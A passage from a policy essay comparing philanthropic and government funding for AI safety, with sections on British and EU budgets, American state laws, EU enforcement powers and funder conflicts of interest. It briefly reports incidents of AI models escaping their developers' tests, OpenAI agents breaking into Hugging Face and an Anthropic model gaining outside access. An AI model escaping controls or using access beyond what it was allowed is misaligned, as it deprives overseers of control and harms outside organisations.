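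Willing donors still need projects to fund. American charities already spend about $600 billion a year, and Ransohoff thinks they could take another $50 billion without much trouble if donors found the projects compelling. AI safety is a far smaller field. In the middle case, donors could fund about fifty grants a year as large as the $36 million that Redwood Research received in 2025, and in the high case they could fund nearly 240.

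*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to model this limit. In its base case, money for AI safety, strictly defined, rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it that year. About $20 billion accumulates unspent by 2032, and the field catches up in 2033.

Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its estimates of both giving and what the field can use look doubtful. The model assumes Anthropic's founders give $3.68 billion a year to safety, or 4.7 percent of a $78.3 billion pool. The high case above assumes only 2 percent, a 10 percent payout multiplied by a 20 percent safety share. The estimate of what the field can use may be too low, because it starts from $220 million of funding in 2025, when Coefficient alone reported giving $351 million. The model allows the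 field to grow to 4.2 times its 2025 size by 2028. The same growth from $554 million would make room for $2.3 billion, more than enough for the middle case.

Finding enough grantmakers looks manageable. Coefficient has about 180 staff and is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, or about $11 million per employee. At that ratio, donors would need roughly 170 more people in the middle case and nearly 800 in the high one, which is still fewer than the one or two thousand the Gates Foundation employs. But many of the new donors may not want to build such an organisation. Reich finds that rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid a large staff, but can usually have only two of the three. They could give through Coefficient instead, though Berger expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow its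 lead.

Researchers are probably harder to find than grantmakers, because a good safety researcher takes years to train and AI companies want to hire the same people. The number of grant applications is a poor measure of this shortage. OpenAI once received more than 400 applications for 14 grants meant to help AI benefit everyone, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research*, but we can't tell from that how many applicants would use the money well.

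Computing is easier to expand, since a laboratory can run more experiments without hiring anyone. Some current support is small. The AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). It would take 20,000 maximum-size awards to use up $1 billion. Larger experiments on the most capable models could use far more, but only if developers gave outsiders enough access to run them.

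Donors can also help the field grow before most of the new money arrives. Berger advises those who already have cash to spend it faster now, partly to build organisations that can handle more later. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a programme at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, had made a similar argument about his own giving in a December 2025 forum post, saying that a dollar is worth more before everyone else's money arrives. If the field still can't use what donors offer, some will wait and others will give to causes that can use the money. GiveDirectly, for instance, is already expanding its supply of mobile phones so that it can send cash to more poor households.

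### The dependence on AI share prices

All four pools consist mainly of stock in two companies in the same industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The formula starts with the value of the holding, so a 25 percent fall in both companies' shares would cut the middle case from about $1.9 billion to $1.4 billion.

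AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Anthropic still listed two weeks after the November drop, but its shares lost almost a tenth of their first-day closing price in the next two trading days. On the middle assumptions, that fall alone reduced the amount that could reach AI safety by about $110 million a year, roughly what the whole field received in 2024 by the narrower count.

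If AI shares fell because the technology had stopped improving, the field might need less money, which would offset some of this risk. But shares could also fall because borrowing became expensive while the models kept getting better. A serious accident could be worse still, since it might wipe out much of the money for independent safety work just when the need for that work became obvious.

If AI shares fell, charities could lose grants they were counting on, as they did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, but they probably wouldn't have to return money they had already received. Transformer reports Kaufman's view that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned Anthropic stock, even if the whole industry collapsed. Anthropic also has a real product and revenue. But the field may be more vulnerable in one respect than it was when FTX failed. The largest safety donor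 was then drawing mainly on a Facebook fortune, which the bankruptcy didn't affect. If most safety money came from OpenAI and Anthropic stock, a fall in AI shares could hit nearly every large donor at once.

Donors can sell their shares and buy other assets. This is cheaper for them than for most investors, because American donors can give away stock that has risen in value without paying capital gains tax on it. A charity that receives Anthropic shares could sell them and put the money in government bonds.

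Much of this wealth can't be sold for now, because of lock-ups and because the OpenAI Foundation's stock is unlisted, and selling all of it would take years. Some donors may not want to sell even when they can, because many Anthropic employees seem to think the market undervalues the company. Transformer reported in March that buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell their shares.

Donors could protect AI safety funding from a crash without selling all their holdings. In the middle case, three years of grants would cost about $5.6 billion, or 1.5 percent of the holdings included in that case. If donors sold that much as soon as they could and paid grantees up front, a later crash wouldn't affect those three years of work.

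## Setting that estimate against public budgets

In the middle case, AI wealth would supply about $1.9 billion a year for AI safety, and in the low case only about $80 million. The replacement claim holds only if private spending exceeds what governments are likely to budget. Governments currently spend so little that private spending wouldn't have to be large to exceed theirs, but they can raise their budgets quickly once they decide a danger is serious.

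### Britain's institute and the October package

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests powerful AI models before their release and studies how to make them safer. It is the world's best-funded government body that regularly evaluates frontier models, according to 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. By March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

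In October 2025 the government planned to cut the institute's budget slightly, from £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 to £60 million a year until March 2030 (DSIT, 2025). This funding was meant to maintain the institute's current operations, but inflation would have reduced its value every year.

A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute and £165 million for biosecurity. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the Budget on 28 October also included £40 million for a new unit to deal with rogue AI systems. The package came to more than £700 million, but some of that supports British AI companies. The table lists the parts that concern security.

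| Measure | New money | Is it AI safety funding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Yes |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to detect AI systems that escape their intended controls | £40 million | Yes |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Partly; it will use AI against biological threats of all kinds |
| Monitoring of diseases, and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Mostly general biosecurity |
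| Centre to find cyber vulnerabilities in infrastructure | £70 million | Mostly general cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Mostly general cyber defence |
| Cyber security for public services such as hospitals and schools | £24 million | Mostly general cyber defence |
| **Total** | **£479 million** | |

The government hasn't said how many years most of these sums cover. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the laboratory's £100 million came with no time period, and the Treasury gave none for the institute's £120 million. One weak clue is that the Treasury promised £10 million a year for studying AI's effects on jobs, and 凤凰网 reports £23 million of extra funding for a new institute on the economics of AI. If these are the same money, it would last a little over two years.

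Three years is a reasonable assumption, since the institute's existing plan has three full financial years left after this one. The £120 million would then add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to £100 million. If the government spent it over two years, the annual budget would be £120 million.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that exchange rate, the institute and the new unit together would cost about $152 million a year over three years. Counting everything in the table would raise the British total to about $295 million a year.

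### The companies' model credits

The AI Biosecurity Lab will also receive up to £200 million in non-cash support from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the government's contribution. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Earlier in October, the chip maker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research, according to Stan.

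This in-kind support is useful to a laboratory that plans to run large models. But it can't pay a biologist's salary or buy a DNA sequencer, and credits can only be spent on the services of the company that gives them. Their value is also hard to establish, because a company that normally charges £100 million for this much use of its models may spend far less than that to provide it. The "up to £300mn" in the official announcement therefore combines the government's £100 million in cash with something closer to a discount. The comparison below leaves the credits out of both the public and private totals.

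The government is paying for the laboratory at the start, and the Cabinet Office intends philanthropic money to join it so that the work can grow. This reverses the usual order, in which charity pays first and the state follows. Here, private wealth would add to public funding rather than replace it.

### Other governments

Figures for other countries are older and less exact. The American counterpart of the British institute is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff and started with about €46.5 million. It also enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the use of AI, so only part of its budget is AI safety funding.

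Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute in 2024. Singapore put S$50 million into the research centre that later became its AI safety institute. China has a network of existing institutions instead of a single institute, and the network doesn't seem to have a published budget.

| Body | Published sum | Period | Rough yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, plus £120 million | Three years assumed for the addition | $134 million |
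| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Three years assumed | $18 million |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | One year assumed | $50 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | $10 million |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million | Five years assumed | $8 million |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years | $7 million |
| **Total** | | | **about $230 million** |

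This total is probably too low, because it leaves out Japan and South Korea, most research grants to universities, and whatever defence and intelligence agencies spend in secret. The American figure could easily be out of date, but if the British institute is still the best-funded body of its kind, the American one must have less than about $134 million a year. Replacing the British figures with the wider $295 million raises the total to about $370 million, and an estimate of $500 million leaves some room for the omissions.

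### The break-even share

The *break-even safety share* is the part of private giving that would have to go to AI safety for donors to match governments:

*break-even safety share = yearly public budgets for AI safety ÷ yearly private giving to all causes*

If donors give $18.5 billion a year to all causes and governments spend $500 million on AI safety, the break-even share is 2.7 percent. The table gives the break-even share for all three private cases under each estimate of public spending.

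| Public spending on AI safety | Low case ($1.56 billion to all causes) | Middle case ($18.5 billion) | High case ($42.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $230 million (listed bodies) | 15% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| $370 million (wider British count) | 24% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| $500 million (room for omissions) | 32% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| *Safety share assumed in each case* | *5%* | *10%* | *20%* |

Donors would easily outspend governments in the middle and high cases. The middle case assumes a safety share of 10 percent, but donors would still outspend governments even if the true share were a third of that. In the low case, the new money would be less than the British institute's budget alone.

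The comparison also depends on the payout rate. If donors in the middle case paid out only 1 percent of their holdings a year, which is close to what the OpenAI Foundation currently commits, and nothing else changed, they would give $3.7 billion to all causes. About 6 percent of that would have to go to safety to match the lowest estimate of public funding, and 14 percent to match the highest. A 10 percent share would exceed the lowest estimate but fall short of the highest.

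Private donors were probably outspending governments on AI safety before anyone could sell Anthropic shares on the stock market. Coefficient Giving alone reported $351 million for AI safety in 2025, more than the $230 million a year for the listed public bodies. Outspending governments therefore doesn't require a fortune in AI shares. Britain still expanded its institute the following year, so the ministers who approved the expansion either didn't think donors would increase total funding or wanted something other than a larger total.

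### What governments are likely to spend and what they could spend

The calculation so far uses present budgets, but the premise concerns likely future budgets. Official plans can be a poor guide to these. Britain's October 2025 plan implied that the institute would have £60 million in 2027/28, but on the three-year assumption it will have £100 million, two-thirds more. If all the public budgets in the table grew by two-thirds every year, they would reach the middle case's $1.9 billion in a little over four years.

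Such growth would still be small beside what governments spend on other things. DSIT's research budget averages about £14.6 billion a year until 2030, and the institute's original £60 million was 0.4 percent of that. In 2026/27, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, was due to get £327 million from the same budget, and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, £9.2 billion. Britain alone could match the whole middle case by moving 15 percent of UK Research and Innovation's share to AI safety.

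Defence and public health budgets are even larger. Toma counted $63.4 billion a year in American spending on nuclear security, more than seven times the high case for AI safety. In 2020 the US government committed roughly $18 billion within months to Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme. AI donors would give about that much to all causes in a year in the middle case. A state that came to see AI as a comparable threat could outspend any donor.

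British ministers have started to talk about AI in these terms. Chancellor John Healey told Parliament that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI", as Koopman reports. A month later Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and set up a cabinet committee on AI that he chairs. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies next year. But he announced no new money for the institute that day. He also offered its expertise to other countries, which could help them start their own testing or give them a reason not to pay for it.

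There are also good reasons to expect governments to remain cautious. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that Britain will pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it expected in the spring. That is nearly $19 billion, slightly more than all the private giving in the middle case. A state's finances are much larger than a donor's, but little of the money is free for new purposes. Borrowing costs in all the G7 countries have risen to or near their highest level in decades, so Britain's partners face similar pressure.

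The United States could change the total most, because it is rich and its institute's known budget is small. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. According to Transformer's analysis of the results, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it, and he would also have to sign any larger budget for the institute. The first annual budget the new Congress will write from the start is for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Candidates campaigned mainly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so new money for AI might not go to preventing catastrophes. Even if Congress raised the institute's budget tenfold to $100 million, the public total would reach only $320 million, and the middle case's break-even share would rise from 1.2 to 1.7 percent.

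So "likely" is a fair word if governments continue to treat AI safety as a small part of science policy. Even if public budgets grew to $1 billion a year, more than four times the listed total, donors in the middle case could match them with a safety share of 5.4 percent. The premise would fail if a large state began treating AI as a defence matter. An accident could cause that shift sooner than expected from any budget plan.

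### Which money is more reliable

Government budgets are not guaranteed. DSIT warns that its figures are only a guide, and that it may move money away from programmes that don't deliver what it expected. The institute's planned cut from £66 million to £60 million was about 9 percent. Anthropic's shares lost slightly more than that in two trading days after their debut, though donors can protect grantees from such falls by paying them up front.

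A change of government can also change what public money is spent on. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and develop ways to test for them. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and redirected it to work with companies on voluntary standards, concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess AI systems from rival countries, and oppose foreign rules that might burden American companies. Much of the testing for dangerous abilities survived, but a researcher who had expected federal support for broader work on AI safety could have lost it without any cut in the institute's budget.

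Britain had made a milder change four months earlier, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name and moved the focus towards crime and national security.

Donors change their minds too, as the MacArthur Foundation did about nuclear security, and they can do so without a vote. A legislature that wants to close a public institute usually has to debate the closure publicly, and a later legislature can restore the money. But a field with several independent donors can continue after losing one, while a national institute depends on one government.

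An accident may also move public and private funding in opposite directions. Britain announced its package after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which Hürriyet Daily News reports had increased pressure on governments to act. A worse incident could raise public budgets further while reducing the value of donors' shares. But governments without an institute to expand would have to hire staff and build expertise during the emergency.

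## Sorting the work into what money can buy and what needs the law

Donors can probably outspend governments on AI safety, but that makes the state unnecessary only for work that money can buy. One way to sort the work is to ask whether a well-funded private body could do a task if a developer refused to cooperate.

When a company cooperates, a charity that tests its model by invitation does much the same work as an agency that tests it under a statute. The question therefore assumes a refusal, after which only the agency would still have a right to test. A company is most likely to refuse when it has something to hide or when a rival is about to overtake it.

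### Applying the test

| Task | Could a private body do it if the developer refused? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research on safety methods | Mostly | Researchers can study models that anyone can download, but not the inside of closed ones |
| Training researchers | Yes | Universities and charities can do this alone |
| Testing with consent | No | The work ends when the developer withdraws access |
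| Testing without consent | Only from outside | Testers can buy ordinary access to released models, unless the developer bans them |
| Investigating an incident | Only in part | Victims can share their own records, but the developer keeps the rest |
| Binding standards | No | Anyone can write a standard, but companies may ignore it |
| Penalties | No | Only a public authority can fine a company |
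| Halting a model | No | The exception is a body that controls the company |
| Using classified intelligence | No | A government decides who may see it |
| Agreements between states | No | Only states can make them |

Research and training pass the test, and donors already pay for much of both. Testing with a company's consent is harder to classify. It fails the test as worded, but it produces useful results, and a company might look bad if it turned away a respected tester. That pressure to agree is weakest before a release, when few outsiders know that the model exists. The security incidents of summer 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, so a tester with an ordinary customer account could not have caught them.

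Putting testers on the public payroll doesn't by itself give them a legal right to demand access to models. Britain set up its AI Security Institute without that right, so the institute, the best-funded of its kind, has relied on developers' agreement.

Classified intelligence and treaties require a government, whatever the developer's attitude. A laboratory that tests whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon needs to know which details are dangerous, and governments keep many of those details secret. A donor can hire people with security clearances, but a government still decides what they see. Donors can also pay for informal talks between American and Chinese scientists but can't commit either country to anything.

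### What American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect in January 2027. The table compares them with the European Union's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk |
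| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same | Those whose models pose systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Independent audit every year from 2028 | The AI Office can evaluate the model |
| Power to stop a model on safety grounds | No | No | No | Yes |
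| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces such risks. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially misleading statements about these matters or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

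SB 53 also makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework. Previously, a company could drop a safety promise when it became inconvenient, and a donor could only complain. But the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California therefore enforces the promise without deciding how safe a model has to be. A New York bill introduced in May 2026, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would set minimum standards for these frameworks.

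The incident-reporting rules have a large gap. Under all three laws, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody seems to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company might not have to report a similar breach.

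New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits that ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. OpenAI, with recent revenue of about $50 billion a year, takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

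The final New York law forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A more useful provision lets the new state office consider further reporting requirements, so the law could become stronger without another vote.

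Illinois has gone furthest on outside checking. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its audit requirement unique among the three states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, not whether the model is dangerous, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

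These laws may also be less secure than their support suggests. The Illinois bill passed 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the White House is using an executive order to try to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

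### What the European Union can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how they are meant to escalate. The office can first require a company to hand over documents, such as its reports on how a model performs. If those are insufficient, or if the office's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can ask for the source code and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

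Systemic risk here means the risk that the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm, including through cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the maximum fine also applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to its model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. An EU rule can therefore bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once.

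The AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions with companies, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. No fine or recall seems to have followed yet.

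It is also uncertain how far these powers extend. The office is now examining incidents in which models escaped from a company's own tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers them. Lawyers dispute this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the Act does not cover them, the EU could recall a model from the market but might have little power over the experiments before its release, which may be more dangerous.

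### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

A government can sometimes compel disclosure without any law on AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

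Unlike a donor, the FTC can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it if a company doesn't comply. But its authority comes from consumer protection, so it is better suited to pursuing a company that misled its customers than one that built a dangerous model and described it honestly. The agency also chooses its own cases, and new leadership could drop this one.

### Why a larger budget doesn't buy more power

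The EU AI Office could look into the Hugging Face breach without an invitation, which Redwood Research needed. It also wanted information about an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed some documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If Redwood had found its material insufficient, it could only have asked for more.

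The OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of 2025 were more than 3,000 times the AI Office's starting budget. Yet the foundation has no right to see internal documents at Anthropic or Google, and more money wouldn't give it that right. The AI Office would keep all its legal powers even if the EU halved the office's budget, although it would be worse at using them.

Money can still buy influence. A donor can pay journalists to investigate a company, fund campaigns for new laws, or make grants that a developer would like to be associated with. These efforts can work, especially with a company that cares about its reputation. But a company can decide to put up with bad publicity, whereas it faces further penalties if it defies a court order.

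### Why a law also needs money and expertise

A legal right to documents is of little use to an agency that can't understand them. If a developer reports that its model failed to help with a biological weapon, somebody has to judge whether the test was hard enough and whether the company tried seriously to bring out the model's abilities. The researchers who can do this are the ones AI companies want to hire.

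Christoph judges that the AI Office is "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". The unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to assess those models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has since added some expertise. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. Part-time advisers help, but they can't replace permanent staff who follow each company closely.

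The American states have less experience. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. New York has put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois relies on its emergency management agency. Each can hire specialists, but requiring companies to report within 72 hours achieves little if the state then takes six months to find someone who can interpret the report.

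Illinois may also struggle to find enough auditors. Its law requires auditors to understand the safety of frontier models and excludes firms with a financial interest in the developer, and few people meet both conditions. A donor could make a real difference by paying to train auditors before 2028, but the auditors' right of access would still come from the state.

An agency with enough staff may still choose not to act. Christoph looks at the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms that the Commission began to enforce in 2023. The Commission opened several cases within months but imposed no fines from them in the first year. By November 2026, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Supporters of a state handoff sometimes make the government look better than it is by comparing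 its powers on paper with a charity's actual limits.

### The nearest private substitutes

Some private arrangements can restrain a developer without a regulator.

| Arrangement | What it can compel | Does it bind rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Safeguards at OpenAI, or a halt to a release | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Changes to Anthropic's board | No |
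| Insurance | Safeguards, as a condition of cover | Only companies that want or need cover |
| Lawsuits | Evidence, compensation and sometimes a court order to stop | Only the companies sued, though a ruling may influence others |
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing | No |

The OpenAI Foundation probably has the strongest private power over any frontier developer. It appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. The three American state laws give no official that power. The committee could act within days, while a regulator might need months to gather evidence and hear the company's response.

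But these powers owe much to the state. OpenAI agreed to them in October 2025 to settle the concerns of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged its restructuring in court. At the time, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were meant to oversee. The committee also has no authority over Anthropic or Google. If it stopped a dangerous release, a competitor could release a similar model the following week, and the committee would find it harder to act knowing this.

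The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the board. Anthropic says the trust should deal with extreme events and long-term questions and stay out of ordinary business decisions. The trustees receive notice of certain major actions, but the published terms don't let them directly halt a model. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which could take too long in an emergency.

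The trustees can also ask the company for information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, describe this right as broad in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. But Anthropic can withhold material to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the co-founders' majority of the general vote counts here and the original terms still apply, stockholders couldn't weaken the trust without the founders' support. The trust would then be protected from outside investors, but less so if the founders wanted to weaken it.

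Trustees serve for one year and choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. His move was not necessarily improper, but regulators often have rules about how soon their officials can join a company they have overseen.

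Insurers could pressure several companies at once by charging more for risky practices or refusing cover. This works well for fires and car accidents because insurers can set prices using long records of losses. They have no such record for an AI catastrophe, and the damage could exceed anything an insurer could pay. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless a law requires it, as American law does for nuclear power plants.

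Lawsuits come closer to enforcement because a judge can compel evidence and order a company to stop. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the case relies on California's law against unfair business practices. Donors can pay for such cases, but the court holds these powers. Donors also can't pay for private lawsuits to enforce the new state laws, because California allows only its attorney general to seek penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws give private parties no right to sue over violations. Most other claims would have to wait until someone had been harmed.

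Voluntary commitments are easier to obtain. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signers promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. A company that keeps such a promise may learn something useful from its testers, but it also takes on a burden that competitors can avoid.

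A voluntary commitment can become much stronger when a regulator backs it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. Christoph explains that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. If a company under investigation offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The company can then no longer abandon the safeguard when a rival moves ahead, even if it proposed the safeguard itself.

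## Checking whether recipients stay free to criticise AI companies

Private money can fund auditor training, lawsuits and the testers whom developers invite in. That work is much less useful if the people who do it can't publish findings that hurt an AI company. Nearly all the new money is stock in OpenAI or Anthropic, so a finding that damages either company may also reduce the wealth that funds the researchers' grants.

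### How a funder can influence research without asking

A donor who wants friendly results can fund groups that already share the donor's views, without asking any researcher to change theirs. Groups with less welcome views then stay small. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. The accusation is hard to test, because a funder may also reject a group whose plans look weak.

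Donors can also influence which questions researchers ask. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its co-founders. He has argued for helping companies take steps that reduce risk and "don't slow them down". This may well be good advice, but if donors funded only this kind of work, nobody would have studied whether the companies ought to slow down, even if every published result were correct.

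Researchers may also censor themselves because they hope for another grant. A group might delay a report, soften its summary or drop a comparison between two companies. Outsiders can rarely detect this because they never see what the group deleted.

A group that owns a developer's shares has a more direct conflict of interest, because criticising the developer can reduce the group's own funds. Suppose a testing group keeps its $50 million endowment in one developer's stock and publishes a finding that cuts the share price by 10 percent. The group loses $5 million, which would fund half a year's work if it spends $10 million a year.

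The group might not be able to sell the shares just before publication. If it learned about the problem through confidential access to a listed company, the sale could count as insider trading, so it would need to sell before it got access.

A group that owns no shares may still have a donor who does. If that donor holds $1 billion of the same stock, the finding costs the donor $100 million, ten times the group's yearly budget. Some donors wouldn't mind, especially if they think the danger is real. A donor who owns a rival's shares might even gain when a group embarrasses the developer.

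### Evidence from medicine and from AI research

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers, most of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 studies with other funding found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

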